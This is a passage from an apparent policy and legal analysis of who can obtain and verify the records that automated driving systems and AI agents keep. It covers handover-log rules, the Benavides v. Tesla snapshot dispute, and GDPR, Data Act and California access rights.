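Supervised systems are also gaining more freedom to act. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes an April 2026 proposal on manoeuvres that the system starts itself on ordinary roads, including when it isn't prompting the driver to keep their hands on the wheel. After a bad lane change, there would then be a real question about whether the driver or the system started it, even though the driver was supervising throughout.

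So far the UN has chosen to expand the crash recorder and leave the handover log as it is. An August 2026 draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) would add data on supervised assistance to the recorder. It would also make automatic emergency braking a trigger, which NHTSA refused to do in 2024. A related proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would keep the system's warnings to an inattentive driver for the 240 seconds before a collision, long enough to show whether the warnings had gone on for minutes. These changes would be improvements, but the draft would require countries to keep accepting some older approvals until September 2033. A recorder triggered only by a crash or hard braking would also still miss a car that drifted through a red light without hitting anything.

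### Germany, China and Great Britain

Germany's rule predates the UN's. Since 2017, section 63a of the Road Traffic Act has required cars with highly or fully automated driving functions to store the time and satellite position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. The position is an important addition because it lets an investigator match an entry to a particular bend or speed camera.

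The authorities that punish traffic offences may obtain the data on request. The car's registered keeper must also arrange for other people to receive it if they need it to bring or defend a claim over an accident involving the car. This gives an injured cyclist a legal way to get the log. Regulation 157 leaves such access to national law. Researchers can receive anonymised data about accidents.

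The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. An injured person may still be able to sue after that, because Germany's ordinary three-year limitation period for such claims usually starts at the end of the year. Someone hurt in February 2026 can normally sue until the end of 2029, about ten months after the log should have been deleted.

Section 63a sets no penalty for a wrong or missing entry. The Act leaves it to later regulations to settle who must make sure that the car stores the data, and where the data is stored.

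China's GB 44497-2024, a mandatory national standard in force since January 2026, requires cars with automated driving systems to keep handover logs. Like the later UN guidance, it calls for time-stamped events and a fuller recording around collisions. Like Regulation 157, it deals with bad records mainly through testing before sale, and it leaves out supervised systems. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the government is preparing more mandatory standards, based on the UN text, for cars that drive themselves under some or most conditions.

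Great Britain relies more on duties to provide information. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* is guidance for manufacturers that want official self-driving status for a Regulation 157 car. It asks them to explain how to download the log and how long it lasts in the UK. The 2024 Act goes further by letting the government require the company responsible for a self-driving car to collect and share information, and by letting investigators demand more information.

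It also has the toughest response to false records among these driving laws. A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds such information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. The offence covers what the company tells the regulator, not every error in a car's log. Much of the detail depends on secondary legislation.

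In a British civil claim, the car's insurer normally pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A log showing that the system was in control would be strong evidence in that recovery claim, but someone would still have to prove a defect or a mistake. Chen and Hynd therefore oversimplify when they write that such a log would establish that the company behind the system, and not the person in the car, was legally liable.

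### Person or algorithm: the label on a trade

Financial regulators have faced a similar problem, because a person or a program can place the same order for shares. Their solution is to label every transaction, whereas a handover log records only changes of control.

In the EU, investment firms must report their trades to a regulator under rules known as RTS 22. The report has one field for whoever within the firm made the investment decision and another for whoever was responsible for carrying it out. Each field contains a code identifying either a named person or an algorithm. Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 50,000 shares and a program splits the purchase into hundreds of small orders. The first field would identify the manager and the second the program. The report therefore records who authorised an action separately from who or what performed it, unlike the logs in the earlier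 disputes over Muse.

When a person and an algorithm both take part in carrying out a trade, RTS 22 requires the firm to name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria that it set in advance and applies consistently. The report therefore doesn't show that both were involved, but setting the criteria in advance stops the firm from deciding after a bad trade that the algorithm, or a junior trader, had been in charge.

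CME, the Chicago-based operator of futures exchanges, uses a simpler label, flagging each electronic order as "manual" or "automated". An order is manual if a person types it in and sends it, and automated if a program generates or manages it. The fund manager's purchase would be flagged as automated, and the flag would not record the human decision behind it.

Under both regimes, a wrong label is a breach even if nobody lost money. An EU firm that finds an error must cancel the report and submit a corrected one. EU firms must also regularly compare their trading records with samples of the data the regulator received, and the regulator can fine them for inaccurate reports. CME can discipline and fine firms that flag orders incorrectly.

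The firm still fills in the label itself, so a dishonest firm could lie from the start. But an EU firm has to send its report by the end of the next working day, usually before anyone knows which trades will end in a dispute. The regulator then has a copy that the firm can't change without anyone noticing. Regulation 157 requires no such copy of a car's handover log.

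## Where the record is kept and who can delete it: Benavides v. Tesla

After a crash, a Tesla normally compiles a record of what its driver-assistance system detected, sends the record to the company and marks its own copy for deletion. In the lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, Tesla maintained that it had never received the full record. In 2024, the victims' lawyers proved that it had, using a computer that the police had kept from the wreck.

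### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with little lighting. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed while the driver supervises. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

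Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts before the trial in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On a road like this one, Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph. McGee had pressed the accelerator to go faster, which overrode the limit but left the steering on. He and the system were therefore driving at the same time:

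| Function | Who or what controlled it |
|---|---|
| Speed | McGee, through the accelerator |
| Steering | Autopilot, until it "aborted" about 1.65 seconds before impact |
| Emergency braking | disputed: Tesla and the plaintiffs disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled it |

The car reported no cause for the abort. After Autopilot aborted, the car travelled the last 150 feet (46 metres) at 62 mph while the driver was looking at the floor or had only just looked up. An engagement status recorded at impact would read "off", even though Autopilot had been steering two seconds earlier.

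### How the record left the car

Tesla calls the record a snapshot. Bloom described the normal process in the court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, used court records and testimony to reconstruct for The Washington Post what happened that night. Together they give these steps:

1. The Autopilot control unit, a computer in the car, compiled the data into a single package and compressed it.
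2. The car sent the package to Tesla over the air, immediately after the crash at 9:14 p.m.
3. Tesla's servers sent back an automated message confirming receipt. Normally they also unpack the files and index them under the control unit's ID and an ID for the trip.
4. Moments later, the car "unlinked" its own copy, which marked it for deletion.

Unlinking a file removes its name and marks its space as free, but the contents usually stay on the chip until something overwrites them. An ordinary search of the car's files would no longer have found the snapshot, and running the computer again might have overwritten it.

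It's less clear what happened to Tesla's copy. Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony from a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it from the central database. But Bloom found that the snapshot had been on Tesla's servers all along, and Tesla admitted this. Both could be true if someone deleted the index entries or one copy while the files survived elsewhere, but that is a guess.

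### The police visit to a service centre

About two months after the crash, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the meeting. One computer ran the car's central screen, and the other was the Autopilot control unit, which still held the unlinked snapshot.

According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a technician plugged the screen's computer into another Tesla and copied what he could onto Riso's thumb drive. Riso told the jury that, before handing the drive back, the technician said the data were corrupted.

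The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data at the time of the inspection. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that switching the unit on starts automatic processes, which can include software updates. Any of these could have overwritten the snapshot.

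The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla persuaded the investigator not to request the snapshot. Whether or not that is true, the police took the evidence to Tesla, whose product they were investigating, and relied on its technician to tell them what the evidence contained.

### The search and the recovery

The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. They also wanted an augmented video, which Tesla can make from a snapshot to show what the car detected and planned to do. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing cameras and a diagnostic log, but no snapshot. Tesla said it looked for the control unit's ID and the trip ID, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot.

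That was one possible explanation, but the index entry would also have been missing if the package had arrived and the indexing had failed, or if somebody had deleted the entry. Nobody outside Tesla could search its servers. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had no log data beyond what it had already handed over.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for more than five years. They hired a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their data. Tesla proposed turning on the control unit to see what data it held. The hacker objected strongly, and told the Post he would have given that advice if he had wanted to destroy evidence.

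The two sides eventually agreed on terms, and that October the hacker examined a forensic copy of the unit's contents in a Starbucks near Miami airport. The copy let him search the data without running the original computer and risking its contents. Within minutes he found key data marked for deletion, as well as confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

The car's record of the confirmation showed that the upload had succeeded. If the hacker had recovered only the snapshot, Tesla could have maintained that the upload had failed.

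According to Thadani and Siddiqui, the hacker used the data to make an augmented video but did not testify. Moore testified, and in its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) says the plaintiffs' liability case depended on two experts, Moore and Mary Cummings.

### How the owner's copy became Tesla's copy

Before the upload, the only copy of the snapshot was in McGee's car. Moments after uploading it to Tesla's servers, the car unlinked its own copy. The only copy anyone could readily use was then Tesla's, and McGee had no say in how long Tesla kept it. His rights as an owner were also weaker for that copy, since the Driver Privacy Act may not cover a copy on a server.

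Tesla's cars delete files as standard practice once they have uploaded, which is a sensible way to manage limited storage. But the owner is most likely to need the file after a crash, and the snapshot had no equivalent of the memory lock that protects a crash recorder's data.

The plaintiffs recovered the file because the police kept the parts, nothing overwrote the file, and the lawyers found someone who could read it. Owners often lose the parts before anyone can read the file. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson describes cases in which an insurer sold the wreck and its parts ended up all over North America. He advises owners to have the insurer hold the car until someone has worked out what happened.

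Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who also took no part in the case, points to another possible source, a small memory card behind a Tesla's dashboard. Its data can go back to the day the owner bought the car. The format is proprietary and he calls extraction "super painful", but the card could be a backup if Tesla's copy disappears.

The hacker told the Post that Tesla has been tightening access to crash data, and that he couldn't extract the data if the same accident happened today. This is one person's assessment, though few outsiders have as much experience with these computers. Tighter security also protects owners against thieves and attackers. But if the hacker is right, only Tesla could now recover the car's copy after it was unlinked, and an owner's expert couldn't independently check whether the company had received a snapshot.

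### What the recovered data showed

The video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away, then a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It also shows the car planning a path straight through the parked Tahoe. A car at 62 mph covers about 91 feet every second, so these distances convert to very short times:

| Distance | Time at 62 mph | What happened or was possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet (305 m) | 11 seconds | McGee would have had a clear view of the intersection |
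| 350 feet (107 m) | 3.8 seconds | The radar had detected the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs |
| 170 feet (52 m) | 1.9 seconds | The video shows a detected vehicle |
| 150 feet (46 m) | 1.65 seconds | Autopilot aborted |
| 116 feet (35 m) | 1.3 seconds | The video shows a detected pedestrian |

The times assume a constant speed. The abort distance comes from the time in Bloom's order, and the radar distance comes from log data that Tesla also produced late.

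Joel Smith, Tesla's lawyer, told the jury the video showed that McGee had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both readings can be true, because McGee could have seen the intersection for 11 seconds, and the car detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian without sounding an alarm or braking.

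How much the car could have done depends on which detection counts. If a warning had sounded at 170 feet and McGee had taken a typical 1.5 seconds to react, he would have had about 34 feet left to brake. The car could have reacted faster, but a hard stop from 62 mph takes roughly 160 feet on a dry road, so it would have had to brake almost at once to stop in time. Braking later could still have made the impact less severe. At 350 feet, either a warning or automatic braking might have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs therefore had good reason to want the radar data as well as the video.

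But a radar detection doesn't show that the system should have braked. The Tahoe was parked beyond the end of the road, outside the car's lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla in the appeal, argues that braking for objects outside the lane would make cars stop for phantom threats and cause other collisions. Before the trial, even Moore had not said conclusively that emergency braking should have activated.

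### What the data could not settle

By the time of the trial, the two sides largely agreed on who had physically controlled what. They disagreed about what Tesla should have built. Bloom let two claims go to trial, defective design and failure to warn, as she explained in her *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three features:

- a restriction that stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads like Card Sound Road
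- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane

A snapshot can't show whether a reasonable carmaker would have included these in 2019. Tesla says no car in the world at the time could have prevented the crash.

The record also cannot show what McGee would have done without Autopilot. He testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, but also that he knew he was responsible for driving safely. Cummings, the plaintiffs' other expert, conceded that no one could know for certain whether McGee would have reached for his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable.

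The car's longer history showed that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months of ownership. According to Bloom's summary judgment order, he often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. On the final drive, he had received one strikeout and was one warning away from a second. The data made McGee look reckless, but they also showed that Tesla had recorded his misuse for months without significantly restricting his use of the system.

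### Did Tesla hide the snapshot?

After the recovery, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately withholding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. They also said Tesla had wrongly told the court that Autopilot was not engaged before the crash. They asked Bloom either to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial or to treat the car as defective for the purposes of the case.

She refused both in April 2025. She did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had intended to avoid producing the data, and was not persuaded that it had deliberately tried to destroy evidence. The delay had not damaged the plaintiffs' case, because they had all the data three months before the trial. But in her sanctions order she blamed the delay on Tesla's "negligent failure" to find evidence it had held since the lawsuit began. She ordered the company to repay the plaintiffs' reasonable costs for producing,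 evaluating and testing the snapshot and the video, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

Tesla says it searched diligently and made an honest mistake. Smith told the Post that the company had been "clumsy" and called the episode a "perfect storm". He told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding data that helped its defence. Adam Boumel, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said too much had gone wrong for it to be unintentional.

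Bloom's ruling is the best available answer on intent, but she decided only that the plaintiffs had not proved bad faith, for which the law sets a high bar. She did not explain how the index entries came to be missing. Evidence of that would mostly be in Tesla's own systems, so the plaintiffs had to rely largely on what the company gave them to prove what someone inside it had done.

### The verdict and the appeal

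In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

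Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It called the evidence about its handling of the data an irrelevant "sideshow" that had let the plaintiffs' lawyers tell a false story about a cover-up. It argued that Bloom had already rejected the claim of bad faith and recognised that the evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages.

This argument has some merit, because the jury had the snapshot, and Tesla's failure to find it in 2023 has no bearing on whether a car built in 2019 was defective. It is harder to tell whether the dispute changed the result. An unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking told the Post that the dispute probably had a significant impact on the verdict. Nelson and Koopman, discussing the case a few days after the verdict, instead pointed to Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers and its decision to allow Autopilot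 on unsuitable roads. The percentages don't show which of these persuaded the jury.

Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026. Insurance Journal reports that she found ample evidence for the verdict and no new arguments from Tesla.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Several supporters filed briefs on 9 July 2026. The Chamber disputes both the finding of liability and the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, addresses only the punitive damages, which it says should be zero or at most equal to the compensatory damages. The one-to-one limit would reduce the total to about $85 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or order a new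 trial, or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $170 million.

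## What users can demand by law: data-access rights

The plaintiffs in Benavides v. Tesla needed a lawsuit, two computers from the police and a hacker to get the crash data. In the EU, a driver can ask the carmaker for this kind of data without suing, by making an access request, which is a person's legal demand for the data an organisation holds about them or their device. The two main EU laws on such requests are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers data about people, and the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and covers data from connected products such as cars.

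Elena and Jonas are invented users. Elena, in Spain, owns a car that steers itself under her supervision. On 2 November 2026 it hits a parked van, and she wants to know whether she or the system was steering. Jonas, in Germany, shares a marketplace account with an AI agent. The agent sent his address to a buyer, and he wants a list of every step it took that day.

These are the rights they could use, along with California's equivalent:

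| Right | What it covers | Deadline | Form of the answer | Main grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR access | personal data about the person asking | one month, or three for complex requests | full, intelligible copy | unfounded or excessive request; other people's rights |
| GDPR portability | data that the person provided | same | structured, machine-readable | same |
| Data Act | data from using a connected product | "without undue delay" | machine-readable, same quality as the company's own | trade secrets; product security |
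| California | personal information about a resident | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | portable, readily usable | unverified identity; unfounded or excessive request; trade secrets |

### A car owner asks who was steering

Elena writes to the carmaker on 9 November to ask for the engagement status, the pedal and steering data, and any warnings from the two minutes before the crash. She cites both EU laws because they don't cover quite the same data.

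Article 15 of the GDPR gives her a right to a copy of the personal data the carmaker holds about her. This applies even if the log doesn't contain her name, because the GDPR covers anyone a company can identify indirectly, and the carmaker can match the car's identification number to her account. A friend who had borrowed the car could also ask for data about their own driving, but would have to show that they were at the wheel. The US Driver Privacy Act, by contrast, protects only owners and lessees.

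The carmaker has until 9 December to answer. If the request is complex, it can take until 9 February 2027, but it must tell Elena about the delay and explain why by 9 December.

A reply such as "Our records show that the system was off at the time of impact" isn't enough. In C-487/21, a 2023 case about a credit agency that had sent a man a summary of his data, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a copy must reproduce the data fully and faithfully. The court's *Pankki S* judgment, from the following month, repeats this rule and the earlier case's point that a company may have to provide database extracts or whole documents if the data make no sense without them. This also applies to empty fields when the lack of an entry is itself information about the person. If the "override" field in Elena's log is blank, she needs to know whether that means she didn't override the system or the car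 didn't check.

The Data Act is more specific about usable data and requires the carmaker to include the metadata needed to interpret the file, such as what the 3s and 0s in a column stand for. The carmaker must also provide data that it doesn't yet hold but could lawfully get from the car without disproportionate effort. This could help Elena if the file is still in the car, where a GDPR request might not reach it. For cars placed on the market after 12 September 2026, carmakers must give the user direct access to the data by default, where relevant and technically feasible.

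The Data Act covers raw and lightly processed data. Its recitals, the explanatory part of the law, exclude information that proprietary algorithms infer, for example by combining data from several sensors. Engagement status and steering angle should therefore be covered, but the software's detection of a van ahead probably isn't. In Benavides, a request of this kind might have produced the time at which Autopilot aborted but not the path the car was planning. Elena could ask for the inferred information under the GDPR, which covers inferences about people, but she would have to argue that a detected van is data about her.

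Elena can also tell the carmaker to send the data directly to someone else, such as an accident investigator. The carmaker may charge a business that receives the data, but Elena's own copy is free, so it may be cheaper for her to get the file and forward it.

If the carmaker claims that the file contains trade secrets, the Data Act requires it to first try to agree with Elena on safeguards, such as a confidentiality agreement. It can withhold the protected data if they can't agree or if she breaks the agreement. Otherwise, it can refuse only in exceptional cases, by demonstrating that disclosing the particular data is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite the safeguards. In either case, it must give its reasons in writing and notify the national authority, and Elena can challenge the decision. A time-stamped "on" or "off" would rarely justify such a refusal, since anyone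 in the car can see it.

### An agent's user asks what it did

Jonas may be able to look at a history in the agent's app, but the agent provider decides what it shows. Article 15 lets him ask for the underlying data. If his employer had supplied the agent, he would probably have to ask the employer, because a provider that processes data only on a business customer's instructions usually isn't responsible for answering such requests.

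An agent's steps are less obviously personal data than Jonas's name is. In *Pankki S*, the Court of Justice of the EU read the term broadly, to cover information linked to a person by its content, purpose or effect, including information that results from processing their data. "Sent pickup address at 18:21:03" clearly qualifies. Sending the address is an operation on Jonas's data, so he can also ask for its purpose and the specific recipient.

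The case began when employees of a Finnish bank looked up the data of J.M., a colleague who was also a customer, in 2013. J.M. learned of the searches and, in 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, asked who had made them, when and why. The bank explained the reasons for the searches but refused to name the employees. The court ruled that J.M. had a right to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not to the names unless they were essential for exercising his GDPR rights. Even then, the employees' own rights had to be taken into account.

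Jonas should have an easier time getting the "source" column than J.M. had getting those names. An agent has no privacy to protect, and if a human at the provider stepped in, the provider could disclose that a human had acted without giving the name. A provider might object that the ruling concerned people looking up data rather than an agent acting on it, but sending someone's address to a stranger surely calls for at least as much transparency as looking it up.

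Jonas could also use the right to data portability (Article 20). It applies to data that he provided and the company processes automatically on the basis of his consent or a contract. European regulators interpret "provided" data to include activity that a service observes, but not the conclusions the company draws from it. The right covers Jonas's own message accepting $40, but might not cover the agent's decision to send his address, since the agent produced it. The access right is therefore safer to rely on.

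The provider may have to remove some of the buyer's details, but it can't withhold everything because of them. *Pankki S* requires a company to look for a way to give access that doesn't infringe other people's rights. For example, the provider could hide the buyer's name and leave in the times, the commands and their sources.

Trade secrets are a harder question for Jonas than for Elena because an agent's log may contain the provider's hidden instructions to the model, and perhaps the model's reasoning before it sent the address. The leading case is Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula was not a sufficient explanation.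 If a company claims trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or the court, which then decides how much the person can see.

The right to an explanation covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The 24,000-franc sponsorship that an agent agreed to on Sebastian Heyneman's behalf might qualify. Sending a pickup address probably doesn't qualify, although it could matter a great deal to someone with a stalker. Jonas therefore has a strong claim to the list of steps and a weaker claim to an explanation of why the agent took them.

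### Does the Data Act cover an online agent?

For an agent that works purely online, the Data Act's access right almost certainly doesn't apply. The Act gives that right to users of two things:

- A "connected product" is an item that collects data about its use or surroundings and can communicate them. Jonas doesn't own or rent such an item from the agent provider. He might point to the cloud computer that some agents run on, but he has bought a service and not the use of a particular machine.
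- A "related service" is software linked to a connected product so closely that the product would lose a function without it, or software that later adds to or changes the product's functions. An agent that answers marketplace messages on a server does neither.

The Data Act also mentions virtual assistants, which it defines as software that processes tasks or questions and gives access to other services or controls connected products. Many agents fit this definition, but the Act covers an assistant only "insofar as" it interacts with a connected product or related service. If Jonas asks the agent to warm up his car and then to sell his keyboard, the Act covers the first task but not the second, even if both are in the same log. The answer is less clear for an agent that he installs on his laptop and allows to operate it, because a laptop is a connected product.

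The Act's rules on switching between cloud services may offer another route. They let customers export the data their use of the service generated, including output and metadata but not the provider's trade secrets. An online agent could well meet the definition of a cloud service. But the rules are meant to help customers leave a provider, and it would be odd if Jonas had to cancel his agent to find out what it did.

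### Requests made to prepare a lawsuit

Elena and Jonas may both want the data for a legal claim, but at present that is no reason to refuse them. In October 2023 the court ruled that a patient could have a free copy of his dental records even if he wanted them to sue the dentist (C-307/22). It had already held in *Pankki S* that the context of a request does not affect the scope of the right.

Companies can refuse abusive access requests. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a man signed up for a German optician's newsletter, sent an access request thirteen days later, and claimed at least €1,000 when the optician refused it. The optician said he did this habitually. The court ruled that a company can refuse even a first request if it shows that the person's aim was to artificially create the conditions for compensation under the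 GDPR. Someone who requests data to find out why they crashed a car does not have that aim.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws proposed in November 2025, would let companies refuse or charge for requests from people who abuse their GDPR rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Companies would also need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that this could restrict requests for evidence in an employment dispute. A carmaker could likewise argue that a request for evidence about a crash has a purpose other than data protection.

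Companies have reason to complain, since a broad request can cost far more to answer than to send, and some lawyers use requests to search for evidence before a case begins. But the proposed wording covers much more than the optician's problem. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities welcome a clearer rule on abuse but want to tie it to abusive intention. That choice matters for Elena, who has no abusive intention but does have a purpose other than data protection. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would also let companies delay requests or refuse them by presuming that the person already has the information.

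None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the national governments' negotiating position on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should agree its own position in February, and that negotiations between the two can start only after that. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments rejected the Commission's proposed definition of personal data, under which data would not necessarily have been personal even if someone could use them to identify a person. That definition could have encouraged companies to argue that a log indexed only by a serial number wasn't about anybody.

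The package would also change the Data Act. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would give companies an extra ground for refusing data requests if they can demonstrate a high risk that trade secrets would reach entities in countries that protect them poorly. Germany, France and several other countries wanted stronger protection for trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. The extra ground shouldn't affect Elena much unless she sends the file to an expert outside the EU.

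The change to the GDPR would probably hurt Jonas more than Elena, because she also has a right to the data under the Data Act and he has no such alternative. Her right under that law doesn't depend on why she wants the data, as long as she isn't using it to build a competing product.

### California and the rest of the United States

The United States has no general federal right of access to personal data, and the Driver Privacy Act doesn't fill the gap.

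California comes closest to the European model. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, residents can ask larger businesses for the "specific pieces" of personal information collected about them, free of charge, up to twice in 12 months. If they lived in California, Elena could ask for her car's log and Jonas for his agent's. The business must confirm the request within 10 business days and answer within 45 calendar days, which it can extend once by another 45. It doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. If it ignores the request, the resident can complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general but can't sue under the Act, which allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches.

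About twenty other states have privacy laws, and some are narrower. In Texas, where Justine Saint Amour's Cybertruck crashed, residents can ask to access their data, but the right to a portable copy covers only data they "previously provided" to the company. A carmaker could argue that this includes a driver's email address but not the steering angle her car recorded.

### What drivers have obtained so far

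Few drivers have published the data a carmaker sent them after a crash, so it is hard to tell how often a request reveals whether the automated driving system was engaged. The best-documented requests come from drivers who asked companies other than carmakers.

Drivers for Uber and the Indian ride-hailing company Ola had to go to court to enforce a clear legal right to information. Six Uber drivers asked for their personal data and for information about how the company's systems affected their work, including how it matched drivers to passengers and set prices. Ola drivers brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and to give meaningful information about some of their automated decisions.

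A related case was about whether a human or a machine had acted. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers said no human had meaningfully reviewed the decisions. Turki reports that for three of the four, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention, because it hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. The drivers didn't have to prove from Uber's own records that the software had acted alone. This rule would be very useful to a carmaker's customer, but it comes from the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions and probably wouldn't apply to a car's steering.

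The European Trade Union Institute tested the Omnibus on four workplace cases, including ones that involved Uber and Ola. Its researchers concluded that workers would find it harder to get the same results, because employers would have more grounds to resist and workers might need legal help to obtain the data. The institute has a clear interest in the issue, but its prediction follows fairly directly from the wording about other purposes.

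The New York Times reported in 2024 that Kenn Dahl, who leased a Chevrolet Bolt, asked the data broker LexisNexis for his file after his insurance premium rose. He had never dealt with LexisNexis, but the US federal law on consumer reports gave him a right to the file. It was 258 pages long and listed 640 trips by him or his wife, with times, distances, hard braking and sharp acceleration. General Motors had supplied the data. The file showed how the car had been driven but didn't establish which of them had been driving.

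### What the answer may leave out

An access request only covers data that still exists. Once a handover log is full, new entries overwrite the oldest ones, and a company may delete an agent's history on a fixed schedule. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, people can make a company keep personal data that it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim. Elena and Jonas would be wise to demand this in their first letters, because the company could otherwise delete the data on schedule while they argue about access. That argument can take years. J.M., for example, sent his request in May 2018 and got his ruling from the EU court in June 2023.

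The company also does the search, and the person asking can't check it. An access request for the snapshot in Benavides would probably have failed as Tesla's search did, because the same missing index entries would have misled whoever handled it. If Elena doubts an answer, she can complain to the data protection authority. The authority can order the carmaker to provide information, but it needs the staff and expertise to ask for the right file.

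Removing other people's data can also make the record misleading. If Jonas's flatmate also used the account, the provider may remove the flatmate's messages, and some of the remaining steps could then look as if the agent took them without being asked. Replacing the flatmate's name with "other user" would be better than deleting the messages.

Finally, even a complete answer can be hard to use. If the data are machine-readable, Elena may have to pay an expert with the right software to interpret them. The GDPR requires the answer to be intelligible, which should at least get her an explanation of the fields, but it doesn't oblige the carmaker to reconstruct the crash.

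### Victims who are not users

Suppose Elena's car had hit a cyclist instead of a van. The cyclist isn't a user of the car under the Data Act and has no contract with the carmaker.

The GDPR may still help the cyclist, because Article 15 covers anyone whose personal data a company holds, whether or not they are a customer. If the car uploaded images of the cyclist, the cyclist could ask for them, giving the time and place of the crash so the carmaker could find them. The cyclist's right to the engagement status is more doubtful, because it describes the car and its driver. The cyclist would have to argue that it also relates to them because it affects them. That argument might succeed, since the Court of Justice of the EU reads "personal data" broadly, but a carmaker would very likely contest it.

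The other options depend mostly on someone else's help. Elena could use the Data Act to have the data sent to the cyclist's lawyer, but she would have little reason to do so if she suspected that she, not the system, had been steering. Germany avoids this problem, at least for cars with highly or fully automated driving functions, by requiring the registered keeper to share the log with injured people. Elsewhere the cyclist may be able to see the police file, if the police secured the log, or claim against Elena's insurer and leave it to argue with the carmaker over who was driving. Otherwise the cyclist needs a court order for disclosure.

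People who receive an agent's messages are in a slightly better position. The buyer who received Jonas's address could ask the agent provider for the personal data it holds about them, including their own messages and anything the agent noted about them. But the instructions Jonas gave the agent are mainly data about Jonas. If the buyer claimed that the agent had misled them about the keyboard, they might get a copy of the message without learning whether Jonas had told the agent to send it.

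## Who checks the record besides the company

A driver who obtains a log still has to rely on the company that searched for it, extracted it and explained its fields. To check the company's account, someone outside the company must be able to read the data and compare it with other evidence, such as video, the wreck or a second recorder.

### The crash in Katy

At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along Rose Hollow Lane, a 30 mph residential street in Katy, Texas. The street ends at a junction where drivers have to turn right. The car went straight on and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside.

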